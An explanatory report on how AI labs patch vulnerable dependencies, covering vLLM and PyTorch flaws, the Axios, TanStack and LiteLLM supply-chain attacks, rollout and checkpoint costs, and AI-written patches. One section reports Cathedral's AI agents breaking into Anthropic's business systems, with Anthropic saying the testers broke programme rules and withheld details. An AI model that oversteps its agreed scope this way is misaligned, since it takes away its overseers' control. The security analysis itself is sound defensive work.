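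Some accounts describe CVE-2026-4944 as a remnant of two earlier vLLM fixes, but Red Hat's entry does not mention them. NVD's *CVE-2026-22807* (2026) does record another, earlier code-injection flaw in vLLM, published on 21 January. Whether or not the flaws share a cause, a safety setting protects users only if every piece of code that loads a model applies it. vLLM supports more than 100 model designs, and each new one adds another place to check.

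PyTorch, the training framework, had a comparable problem in 2025. Liu and colleagues describe a critical flaw in versions up to 2.5.1 that let a malicious model file run code even when developers loaded it in a way they had believed was safe. Besides installing the fixed version, a lab that loads models from outside may need to find out which files it loaded with the old one.

### Flaws shared between inference engines

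Developers copy code between inference engines, so one mistake can require several patches. In November 2025 the security company Oligo described an unsafe way of passing data between processes that it had first found in Meta's Llama Stack and later in several inference engines. According to a comment in the affected SGLang file, the code was adapted from vLLM.

The projects patched at very different times. Meta fixed Llama Stack in October 2024, and Nvidia fixed its engine, TensorRT-LLM, in spring 2025. vLLM published an advisory in May 2025 but left the flaw in an older part of the engine that it had already stopped using by default. When Oligo published its account, more than a year after Meta's patch, Modular had fixed its Max server, but SGLang's fixes were still incomplete. A dependency scanner would not have warned SGLang's users, because it looks for known packages and versions, and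 copied code no longer carries the original package's name.

Engines can also fail in similar ways without sharing code. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, tested vLLM and SGLang by sending many valid requests at once and varying their timing. They ran the tests for eight hours on each engine with a small model, and report 15 potential flaws, of which developers confirmed ten and two received CVE numbers. Their breakdown by type adds up to only 13:

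| Type of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request affects another's output | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| One request slows down others | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The server crashes or hangs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the most serious type of flaw, part of one user's request could appear in the answer to another user. Both engines save time by keeping intermediate results in memory and reusing them across requests, so both need to keep those results separate. Zhao and colleagues don't trace any of the failures to copied code, and the shared design is enough to explain the resemblance. Whether the cause is copied code or shared design, a lab that learns of a flaw in one engine has reason to check the others it runs without waiting for a second advisory.

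### How soon attackers act

Attackers can start developing an exploit as soon as a fix is public. vLLM's second fix was public for 19 days before disclosure, and version 0.14.1 was public for two to nine days before disclosure. Anyone who compared the new code with the old could have found the leak in that time. BoundaryX may have found the Log4j flaw the same way.

Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) reproduces an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which recorded no exploitation of the flaw but judged that attackers could automate an attack and take complete control of a server. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a statistical model, estimates the chance of attacks in the next 30 days at about 1% (a score of 0.0108), which is higher than the scores of roughly 60% of known flaws. The severity score of 9.8 measures how much harm an attack could do and how easy it would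 be, not how likely it is.

Log4Shell, which attackers exploited almost immediately, was much easier to use than the vLLM attack. It needed only a short piece of text in a log, while the vLLM attack required a server with a video model and a second flaw in the decoder. The absence of known attacks is weak evidence that none occurred, because many attempts go unrecorded.

Attackers have exploited other AI software within weeks. Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, had a critical flaw that entered the CVE catalogue on 7 April 2025, a week after the fixed version came out. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws 28 days later, on 5 May, so the first attacks must have come before then.

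For software in general, attacks on exploited flaws often begin by the day of disclosure. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, found that 32.1% of those it added to its list in the first half of 2025 had been attacked on or before the day their CVE entries appeared, up from 23.6% in 2024. The share of all flaws attacked this early is much smaller, because most flaws are never exploited and so never reach the list. But when attackers do exploit a flaw, a team that patches on the day of disclosure still has roughly a one in three chance of being too late.

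Flaws can also exist for years before anyone discloses them. In the packages that Liu and colleagues studied, the median flaw had been present for 56.2 months before disclosure, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. An attacker who found one before disclosure could have exploited it without any advisory to warn the victims.

When attacks begin this early, the first useful step may be to reduce exposure before a patch is ready. Red Hat found no workaround for the vLLM flaw that met its standards for ease, stability and wide use. But servers without a video model were unaffected, so an operator could have switched off video models for a few days while it tested version 0.14.1, losing only that service in the meantime.

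## What AI labs have reported about their own dependency incidents

AI labs normally handle fixes from projects such as vLLM in private. But OpenAI, Anthropic and the French lab Mistral have published accounts of several incidents that began in other people's software. The companies describe what they shut down, what they left running and how long some steps took, but not how many engineers took part or what other work those engineers put off.

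These reports are also selective. Unless a law or contract requires a report, a lab decides which incidents to describe, and it has most reason to describe one when customers have to act or have already noticed a problem. A lab is unlikely to publicly report a flaw that it patches in an afternoon. The published cases therefore probably include too few routine fixes and too many malicious packages, which are library releases that an attacker has altered to do harm.

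### The malicious Axios release

Axios is a JavaScript library that programs use to send requests over the internet. On 31 March 2026 attackers compromised it, and an automated workflow at OpenAI downloaded and ran a malicious version. OpenAI used the workflow to sign its Mac apps, including ChatGPT Desktop and the coding tool Codex. Macs use an app's signature to check which company made it, so anyone who stole OpenAI's signing certificate could have passed off malware as an OpenAI product. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the certificate probably did not leak, partly because of the order in which the workflow ran the malicious code and loaded the certificate, but the company treated it as stolen anyway.

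OpenAI blamed two faults in how it had configured the workflow, one of which was the use of a floating tag. The workflow ran on GitHub Actions, a service that lets developers reuse ready-made steps called actions. A developer can select an action by a commit hash, which identifies one exact version, or by a tag, a label that the action's owner can later move to different code. A workflow that relies on a tag can therefore start running new code that nobody at the company chose.

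The other fault was the lack of a minimum release age, a setting that makes a package manager reject any version published too recently. The delay gives other people time to find and remove a malicious release. The setting matters even for a team that pins actions to commit hashes, because a pinned action can still download the newest version of a package each time it runs.

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 10 April and said it would revoke the old certificate on 8 May. After that, Macs would block new downloads and first launches of any app signed with it, including genuine OpenAI apps that users had not updated. The company said it was allowing this time to minimise disruption, but would revoke the certificate sooner if it found any misuse. It had already stopped new notarisation with the old certificate. Notarisation is Apple's check on Mac software, and without it a Mac would reject a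 fake app unless the user overrode the warning.

OpenAI had therefore blocked the most dangerous use of the certificate and postponed the step that would interrupt its customers. It had published new versions of the apps by 10 April, so it spent most of the next 28 days waiting for users to install them. The revocation was planned for 38 days after the malicious run. Even if extra engineers had eliminated the first ten days, they would have shortened that period by only 26%. OpenAI does not say when it noticed the malicious run, so outsiders cannot tell how those ten days were divided between detection and repair.

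### A second attack during the rollout

In May 2026 attackers compromised TanStack, a widely used set of JavaScript libraries, as part of a broader attack called Mini Shai-Hulud. The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices and, through them, some of the company's internal code repositories. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published on 13 May, says that the attackers took a limited number of credentials but no other information or code. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had used the stolen credentials.

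OpenAI isolated the affected systems and accounts, ended users' sessions and replaced every credential in the affected repositories. It also "temporarily restricted code-deployment workflows". Such a restriction keeps some or all finished code from going live, but developers can still write and review new code. It can also help prevent an attacker with stolen credentials from adding malicious code to a release. OpenAI does not say how long the restriction lasted, which products it covered, or whether it moved developers from other work to the response.

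Version numbers give a rough idea of OpenAI's other work between the two attacks. Codex CLI 0.119.0, the first release of the command-line coding tool with the post-Axios certificate, was out by 10 April. Version 0.130.0, the last before the next certificate change, was out by 13 May. If OpenAI numbers these releases in order, it published about eleven new versions in roughly a month, while users were still replacing their old apps and the company was strengthening its defences. The Axios response therefore did not halt this product for long, though the version numbers don't show whether the work slowed down or how much of it concerned security.

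After the malicious Axios release, OpenAI sped up its phased rollout of several protections, including minimum release ages and software to check where new packages came from. The two devices did not yet have the settings that would have blocked the malicious download. The TanStack disclosure came 43 days after the Axios release, so these settings took more than six weeks to reach every machine that needed them.

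A phased rollout can be a sensible precaution, so it doesn't by itself show that OpenAI gave the work too low a priority. A new setting on every developer's machine may break the tools they use, and a company that tries it on a small group first can find the problems before they affect everyone. OpenAI may also have begun with the machines it considered most dangerous, such as those that sign apps. Judging whether the pace was cautious or neglectful would require knowing how many devices had the settings by early May and what was delaying the rest. The statement does show that a lab can identify the right protection, speed up its rollout, and still be exposed when the next attack comes.

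The TanStack attack forced OpenAI to replace its signing certificates again, because the affected repositories contained them. OpenAI set the new revocation date for 12 June, five weeks after the previous one, so Mac users had to update twice.

At Mistral, the same attack led to malicious versions of the packages that customers use to connect to its models. Mistral (2026) traced the incident to one developer's device and reported no effect on its wider infrastructure. The JavaScript versions were available for about three hours from late on 11 May, and the Python version for about three hours early on 12 May. The JavaScript versions did not work because they referred to a missing file, but the Python version ran a script that collected credentials.

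Mistral marked the incident as mitigated on 13 May and closed its investigation the next day. Because Mistral had customers downstream of it, just as it was downstream of TanStack, removing the packages did not complete the cleanup. Anyone who had installed one still had to clean the machine and replace every secret it could reach. Mistral also told customers to check caches and stored software images for copies, which can reinstall a bad version after its publisher has withdrawn it.

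### Pausing work with a supplier

A lab can also be exposed through a supplier's dependencies. In late March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source Python library that connects applications to AI services. These versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but the companies affected included Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers. The breach may have revealed how some of them select and label their training data.

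According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but continued its current projects. Google was also assessing the breach, and Anthropic had not commented publicly on whether it was exposed.

This is an unusually direct contrast between stopping and carrying on, but the evidence for it is thin. The report relies on earlier reporting by Wired, and Meta had made no public statement. The Next Web supposes Meta judged that the risk to its training methods outweighed the cost of the pause. That is plausible, but Meta may also have shared more with Mercor than OpenAI had, or may have had another supplier ready. Meta was deciding whether to keep sending work to a breached supplier, so its decision does not show whether its engineers dropped other projects to deal with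 the consequences.

After a November 2025 breach at Mixpanel, an analytics company, OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its production services while it investigated. The exposed data may have included the names and email addresses of people who used OpenAI's developer platform. OpenAI could keep answering customers' requests without an analytics tool, but to remove an inference engine it would need another one ready.

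### Cathedral and Anthropic's business software

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems in less than 12 hours. They got in through other companies' software, which Anthropic used for tasks such as sales and administration. In a draft report, Cathedral said the agents had reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about advanced models. The test was part of a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for flaws. Neither company has named the suppliers, according to Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*.

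Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held some business contacts and basic account records. It said that Cathedral had not reached source code, customers' conversations with Claude, or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first tried for days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. If so, the 12 hours cover only the successful part of a longer attempt.

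An Anthropic spokesperson said the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that "we shut off their access the same day" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic did not say how many hours after Cathedral's first entry it shut off access, and "some" implies that other activity went unnoticed. The company found no evidence that anyone else had used the same flaws.

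Anthropic disabled the affected tools and switched them back on once the suppliers had confirmed fixes, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post report. Like the buyers of products that contained Log4j, Anthropic had to wait for its suppliers. It could do without the tools in the meantime, although this presumably inconvenienced the staff who relied on them.

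The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral presented its findings as a warning to American companies that weaknesses in ordinary business software could endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken some of the programme's rules and not disclosed everything it had done. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible.

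Both have a reason to argue as they do, since Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, and Anthropic has a reputation to protect. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI coding company Cognition, gave a more independent opinion after reading the draft at the Washington Post's request. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem. He said that managing the outside applications that connect to a company's systems is hard for everyone, but that Anthropic could have done better.

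The disagreement is mostly about what the access could have led to. Salary records and internal messages are sensitive, and messages can also help an attacker plan a further intrusion. But Cathedral's reported findings include no route from the business systems to the model weights, so the case is much better evidence about Anthropic's office software than about the systems that run Claude.

### Accidental flaws in labs' own services

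In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced this to a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that its servers used to fetch stored user information. The library reused a pool of connections for different requests. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request could pick it up. Usually this caused an error, but sometimes the data looked valid and the wrong user received it.

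The bug became a serious problem at 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, when OpenAI changed its own server in a way that greatly increased the number of cancelled requests. Over the next nine hours, the bug may have exposed payment-related information of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in that time. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, wrote a patch for redis-py and sent it to the library's maintainers. It restored the service first and chat history later. It also added a check that the data returned belonged to the user who requested it.

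OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, which prevented further leaks before a fix was ready. Extra staff could not have done that. Customers could see how long the repair was taking, which would have put pressure on the company to move people onto the problem, although OpenAI did not state in its account whether it did so. OpenAI also wrote the upstream fix itself. A lab whose engineers understand a library can shorten the wait for its maintainers in this way.

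The failure resembles the mixing of users' requests that Zhao and colleagues found in vLLM and SGLang, though redis-py fetches stored data rather than running a model. A 2025 case involved software closer to an inference engine. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse that August and September. Two came from Anthropic's own routing and configuration. The third was in XLA:TPU, a compiler that turns a model's code into instructions for TPUs, Google's AI chips.

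A language model writes by calculating how likely each possible next piece of text is and picking from the likeliest. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find those candidates, and the compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong ones. A workaround Anthropic had added in December 2024 for a related problem had been hiding the bug. Engineers removed the workaround in late August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, and the bug began to affect users.

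Anthropic undid the change for its Haiku 3.5 model on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It later did the same for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers had been unable to reproduce the bug there. It switched to an exact method that was slightly less efficient while it worked with the compiler's developers on a permanent fix. As in the redis-py incident, the lab protected users without waiting for an upstream release.

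Engineers spent much of the delay working out what was wrong. Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The bug could also appear or vanish depending on which operations ran before and after it, and complaints about three bugs were arriving at once. Pausing other projects might have helped by leaving engineers fewer recent changes to rule out.

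This fault affected quality, and no attacker was trying to exploit it, so it is only partly comparable to a critical security flaw. Anthropic could keep Claude running while it investigated, and it could return to older code because its own recent change had exposed the bug. Returning to the previous month's version of Log4j would not have helped a team in December 2021, because the flaw had been there for eight years. Anthropic notes that it does not usually share this much technical detail about its infrastructure, so the lack of similar accounts is not evidence that such faults are rare.

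### How the response to a malicious package differs

Most of the labs' detailed accounts of security incidents in open-source libraries concern malicious packages. These accounts are an imperfect guide to how a lab would patch an accidental flaw such as Log4Shell, which calls for different work.

| | Malicious package | Accidental flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Safe version | Usually an older one | Usually a newer one |
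| When harm begins | When the package runs | When an attacker exploits the flaw |
| First step | Isolate the affected machines | Install the fix, or reduce exposure until there is one |
| Next step | Replace any credentials the package could reach | Check whether anyone exploited the flaw earlier |

A team can avoid harm from an accidental flaw by upgrading before anyone exploits it. A malicious package may steal credentials within minutes, and an attacker can keep using them after the package is removed, until someone revokes them. A lab's remediation time for a malicious package therefore depends heavily on how quickly it can find and replace credentials, which is mostly a job for security staff and the people who run its systems. For an accidental flaw in an inference engine, more of the remediation time would be spent testing and deploying a new version.

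OpenAI restricted deployments after the TanStack attack because an intruder might have been inside its systems. When an accidental flaw is disclosed, a lab may have no sign of an intruder and may need its deployment system to install the fix, so a general freeze could delay the patch unless the lab exempted it.

A minimum release age can keep out malicious releases, but it also delays urgent fixes. A one-day minimum would have kept out the malicious versions of LiteLLM and Mistral's packages, all of which disappeared within hours. But a team with a seven-day minimum in December 2021 would have had to wait until 17 December to install Log4j 2.15.0, a week after its general release and well after attacks had begun. A one-day minimum would have delayed that fix by only a day, though it would give less protection against malware that takes longer to find. Some package managers let a team exempt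 a particular package from the delay, but then somebody has to confirm quickly that the urgent release is genuine.

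## Patching inference servers and training runs inside a lab

In a public repository, the visible work on an accidental flaw usually ends when the fix is merged. At a lab, merging an upgrade of vLLM or PyTorch doesn't update the machines that are already running. Engineers still have to build an image that packages the new version with the software it depends on, test it on the lab's models and chips, and then load it onto machines that are serving customers or are halfway through a training run.

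The most detailed public accounts of this work come from Alibaba, ByteDance and Meta. These companies run systems similar in type and scale to those at Anthropic and OpenAI, but applying their accounts to either lab involves some inference.

### Updating inference servers

Engineers first have to find the servers that need the fix, and version numbers may not be enough. NVD's *CVE-2026-27893* covers every vLLM version from 0.10.1 up to 0.18.0, but it appears to be the same flaw that Red Hat says mainly affects servers that load the NemotronVL or KimiK25 models. A lab that records each server's models and settings as well as its vLLM version could start with the few exposed servers, rather than having to treat every server in that range as urgent.

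Engineers can then block the exposed feature while they prepare the update, as OX Security suggested for video models after the critical vLLM flaw of February 2026. This may take one engineer a few minutes if the lab already has a switch for it.

Engineers then rebuild the image. A new engine release may need a newer PyTorch or newer chip software, so a fix of a few lines can bring many other changes, and engineers have to test them all.

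*RTP-LLM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba tests and releases changes to an engine that serves about 100 models. The team chooses tests according to which models, number formats and server layouts a change affects, and runs a broader set before each production release. It compares the engine's outputs with reference answers, and its speed with that of the old version under the same load. It also checks that the engine releases memory correctly when a request is cancelled or times out. A version that passes goes to a small part of production, where the team compares its errors, odd outputs, delays and resource use with those of the current version. If the new version does worse, the team pauses the rollout and may revert to the old one. Testing on real traffic is necessary because some faults appear only under sustained load, on mixed hardware or across a large fleet.

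Output quality is especially hard to test. A broken web server usually returns errors, but a language model with a faulty inference engine may keep giving fluent answers that are slightly worse. One of the Claude bugs of August 2025 degraded some of Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours, according to a company notice quoted by Willison (2025), even though Anthropic normally deploys changes to a small group first. The company also runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and has to validate every infrastructure change on all of them. In an emergency, a lab must either wait for all these checks or decide which ones to skip.

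### Central control

Once a new version passes testing, a lab can deploy it much faster than thousands of separate projects could upgrade Log4j, because one organisation controls the servers. Mistakes also spread quickly for the same reason. On 24 June 2025, an incorrect routing rule made most requests to OpenAI's main developer service fail. Engineers removed the rule and restored the service 13 minutes after the problem began, according to OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025). The company promised stricter reviews and staged rollouts for such changes.

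A bad update to the servers themselves can take much longer to undo. Earlier that month, a routine daily update to the operating system cut many of OpenAI's GPU servers off from the network. Errors in ChatGPT peaked at about 35%, and full recovery took more than 15 hours, partly because OpenAI had no emergency tool for reconnecting the servers and had to reinstall software on them. OpenAI then turned off automatic daily updates on these machines so that it could schedule the updates itself. This makes a similar outage less likely, but security fixes for the operating system now arrive only when somebody schedules them.

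A lab also controls patching only on its own servers. Anthropic deployed a fix for a routing fault on 4 September 2025 and finished rolling it out to its own services and Google Cloud by 16 September. The rollout on Amazon's Bedrock service was still under way when Anthropic published its account of the fault. Customers of the same model may therefore get a security fix on different dates, depending on where they buy access.

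### Private versions of open-source engines

Some labs run a fork, which is their own modified copy of an open-source inference engine. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, said in 2025 that it had built its engine on a copy of vLLM more than a year old and had heavily customised it. When vLLM publishes a fix, a lab running a fork cannot simply install the new release, because that would remove its own changes.

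A lab that has forked an inference engine has two main ways to patch it. Engineers can copy only the fix into the fork, which is quick if the surrounding code is unchanged. If the lab has rewritten that code, they have to work out how the flaw appears in their version and write an equivalent fix. Alternatively, they can merge the whole upstream release, which may contain hundreds of unrelated changes, and resolve every conflict with their own code. This takes longer but makes the next fix easier to apply. Guo and colleagues give the repeated work of such merges as one reason Alibaba maintains its own engine, although they think many organisations would do better to extend an existing one.

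Public forks give some idea of the delay. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 3,820 active forks of popular GitHub projects and measured how long 33,767 changes took to get from creation to the last fork that adopted them. The median was 3.17 days, but a tenth took more than 50 days. Pulling the upstream change into forks accounted for 72.9% of the time. These figures exclude changes that forks never adopted. Zhu and colleagues also examined 153 cases in which a repository seemed to lack a security fix made elsewhere in the same family of forks, and confirmed 83 as potentially vulnerable.

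Forks that pulled in changes more often tended to have longer average delays, and 414 forks that had done so more than 1,000 times still lagged by over ten days on average. The frequent updaters may have been following faster-moving projects, or taking only some of the changes. Labs have paid staff and more to lose, so they may do better than these forks, but their private changes may also be larger and so harder to merge with updates.

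A missing fix does not always leave a fork vulnerable. *Did You Forkget It?* (2025) quotes a maintainer of a Linux fork for ARM chips who pointed out that flaws specific to x86 chips do not affect the fork, even though it still contains the vulnerable code.

A lab can avoid much of this work by contributing its changes upstream. The vLLM project reported in 2026 that a deployment of its engine ranked first for speed among 12 providers of Qwen 3.5, and that all the optimisations in that deployment were in the public code or on their way there. The project has an interest in promoting its engine, but the result shows that a service can be fast without a private fork.

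### A rolling update with numbers

In a rolling update, engineers replace the software on some servers while the rest keep working. Each server is out of service for a while because vLLM and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM tie the engine to the loaded model. *ShuntServe* (2026) explains that the new engine cannot start until the old one has shut down.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that a server starts in less than a minute if it only has to load a model's weights. But in current versions of vLLM, loading the weights is only 5–11% of the startup time, according to *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026). The longest stage is compilation, which adapts the model's calculations to the chip. vLLM saves the compiled result on the server's disk for next time, but a new version of vLLM may have to compile again.

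If a fleet has M servers, engineers update b at a time, and each batch takes t minutes, then

rollout time = (M ÷ b, rounded up) × t

and M − b servers are still available during each full batch. Suppose a lab has 1,000 servers and needs 850 of them at the busiest time of day. Each batch takes 20 minutes, which includes finishing current requests, restarting and checking the servers.

| Servers per batch | Rollout time | Servers still available |
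|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 hours 20 minutes | 990 |
| 50 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 950 |
| 150 | 2 hours 20 minutes | 850 |
| 250 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 750 |
| 1,000 | 20 minutes | 0 |

The lab can patch at most 150 servers at a time and still have enough running at the busiest time. With batches of 250, it would have to turn some customers away or let everyone's requests slow down. Guo and colleagues favour limiting how many requests are accepted, because accepting too many can also harm those already in progress.

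With spare servers, the lab could update in larger batches. If it could get 100 extra servers at short notice and start them with the new version, it could update 250 at a time and still have 850 available. The rollout would take 1 hour 40 minutes, including 20 minutes to start the spares. With eight GPUs per server at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the spares would cost about $4,000 for that time.

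Most labs would also update a few servers first and watch them for problems. If the lab updated ten servers and watched them for two hours before continuing, the whole process would take 4 hours 40 minutes with batches of 150, or 3 hours 40 minutes with batches of 250. The lab therefore has to choose both the batch size and how long to watch the first servers. Watching for less time gives attackers less time to exploit the flaw, but makes it more likely that a bad version reaches the whole fleet.

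### Checkpoints and interruptions in training

A training run is harder to update because its GPUs work together on one calculation. *MoFa* (2025) notes that the failure of a single GPU can halt the entire job. Labs therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of everything needed to resume, including the model's weights, the state of the algorithm that adjusts them and the number of steps completed. After a stop, the machines load the latest checkpoint and repeat any work done after it was saved.

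Large runs stop often anyway. The usual reference point is Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or one every three hours. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), which repeats these figures, adds that Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Newer figures come from ByteDance and Meta:

| Training | GPUs | Interruptions | Time spent on useful training |
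|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 2024 | 16,384 | One every 3.1 hours | Over 90% |
| ByteDance, 2025 | 9,600 | About one every 12 hours in one run and 6 in another | Up to 97% |
| Meta, 2026 | About 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 95–97% |
| Meta, 2026, ordinary method | About 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 44% |

The ByteDance intervals are calculated from incident counts in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reports 175 incidents in a three-month run and 125 in a one-month run, including planned stops. Engineers stopped the one-month run 31 times to change code or data, about once a day, so interrupting a large run to change its software is routine at ByteDance.

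Both Meta rows come from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). If its servers failed at the same rate as those in the 32,000-GPU job, a 100,000-GPU job with eight GPUs per server would fail about once every 50 minutes. The 18-minute figure implies a much higher failure rate per server, which the paper does not explain. Each restart took up to ten minutes, leaving as little as eight minutes of training between failures.

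ByteDance halts training at once to make urgent code changes, such as bug fixes. It holds other changes until the next failure, or for 24 hours by default if no failure occurs sooner. Security patches could follow the same rule.

### What it costs to stop a run

The cost of a stop is

cost = N × p × (D + L)

where N is the number of accelerators (GPUs or similar chips), p is the price of one accelerator for an hour, D is the downtime in hours and L is the hours of work lost since the last checkpoint.

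Suppose a run uses 16,384 GPUs at $3 an hour each, or about $49,000 an hour. Wan and colleagues found that restarting a job of that size after a code change took 65 seconds when they replaced the code and left each machine's software environment in place, and 768 seconds when they put the whole job back in the queue. The last row of the table is for a case in which the new version fails and the lab takes two hours to return to the old one.

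| Type of stop | Downtime | Work lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick restart, checkpoint saved just before | 65 seconds | None | $890 |
| Full restart, checkpoint saved just before | 768 seconds | None | $10,500 |
| Full restart, last checkpoint 15 minutes old | 768 seconds | 15 minutes | $22,800 |
| Failed upgrade | 2 hours | 30 minutes | $122,900 |

A lab that plans to stop a training run can save a checkpoint first, so it should lose almost no work. But engineers at ByteDance sometimes go back several steps to confirm that the new code produces exactly the same results as the old, so the lab runs those steps twice. A patch to the operating system or a chip driver would also probably need the slower restart.

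Even the $22,800 stop is a small fraction of the cost of a 54-day run, about $64 million at these prices. A lab can reduce that cost further by preparing the patch and installing it at the next failure, when the run has to restart anyway. If failures came at random at the Llama 3 rate, the average wait would be about three hours. At 100,000 GPUs, it would be 18 minutes.

Meta's newer method complicates this because the whole run no longer stops for every failure. It divides the GPUs into groups, each with a full copy of the model, and restarts only the group that contains the failure while the others continue. This cuts the stall from ten minutes to three and raises useful training time from 44% to 80%. To patch every machine, a lab would have to stop the whole run deliberately or update the groups in turn, with old and new versions working together for a while. Salpekar and colleagues tested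 how the method handles failures but not upgrades.

### Why a lab may isolate a run instead

The stronger reason to leave a run alone is that the new version might change it. If an upgrade slowed training by 1% for the remaining 30 days, it would cost about $354,000 at the prices above, more than 15 times the $22,800 cost of stopping the run. A subtle change in the arithmetic could be worse, because engineers might not notice it until the run had continued for days with the altered results.

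Isolating a pretraining run can make it safe to delay a patch. The run does not take requests from outside users, so an attacker usually needs some other way in. The lab can cut the run's connections to the internet, limit who can log in, and load only data and model files from trusted sources until it installs the fix at the next convenient stop. This works for flaws that an attacker has to reach from outside, but does much less against a malicious package already running on the machines.

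Runs that use reinforcement learning are more exposed, because the model generates answers during training and may use outside tools. But the servers that generate those answers hold no lasting training state, so a lab can restart them without going back to a checkpoint. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes repairing a serving component without having to restart the trainer. A lab may therefore be able to patch a flaw in vLLM during such a run without interrupting the trainer, as long as the new version gives sufficiently similar outputs.

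### Where more engineers would help

Engineers from other projects can shorten some of these steps, but many depend on machines or on a deliberate wait.

| Step | Effect of more engineers |
|---|---|
| Find affected servers | Large if records are poor, small if they are good |
| Block the exposed feature | Small |
| Adapt the fix to a private fork | Useful if they know the fork |
| Build the image | Almost none |
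| Test speed and output quality | Helps with writing tests and investigating failures, but the tests still take time to run |
| Watch the first servers | Almost none |
| Update the remaining servers | Small, since spare servers matter more |
| Restart a training run | Almost none, unless something goes wrong |

*Beam Model Technical Report* describes a serving repair in which 41.5% of the time passed before the restart, 52.0% between the restart and the server passing its health checks, and 6.5% between those checks and the first completed request. Extra people could have shortened mainly the time before the restart.

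Most of the time it takes to restart a training run is also machine time. At Meta, setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step then took several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. Engineers can reduce these times by redesigning the system in advance, as Meta did, but adding people on the day a flaw is disclosed would make little difference.

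### AI agents that write and test patches

AI agents can already do part of the engineering work. Google's Chrome security team fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases in 2026, more than in the previous 23 releases combined, according to AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter. One agent proposes several patches, another chooses among them, and others write tests before a developer reviews the result. Google estimates that automated sorting of bug reports saves its developers hundreds of hours a month. It has not published how many of the patches caused new problems or were withdrawn.

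The evidence on the quality of AI-written patches is mixed. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six complex flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing the program's behavior. According to Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, 26.0% of the patches succeeded, while 53.9% left the flaw open, added another, or both.

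Wheeler also cites a review by the security company Trail of Bits, which found that some prompts had told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbidden them to run tests. By its count, 86% of the patches blocked the attack supplied with the test. This is compatible with the 26.0% result, because a patch can stop one attack and leave other routes open. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, similarly says that benchmarks often give credit for a patch that stops a crash without fixing the underlying bug. Newer models have since replaced the two that were tested, so the 26.0% is probably too low for current systems.

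It is also a poor estimate for dependency upgrades. When vLLM publishes a fix, a lab's agent can adapt it to the lab's fork instead of inventing one, then check that both versions block the same attack. This is closer to what Alibaba's agents do when they add support for a new model. Guo and colleagues found that agents can add this support quickly when they have a reference version and clear tests for correct output. Making the result run fast still depended on experienced engineers, who had to judge how the model, the chips and the workload would interact.

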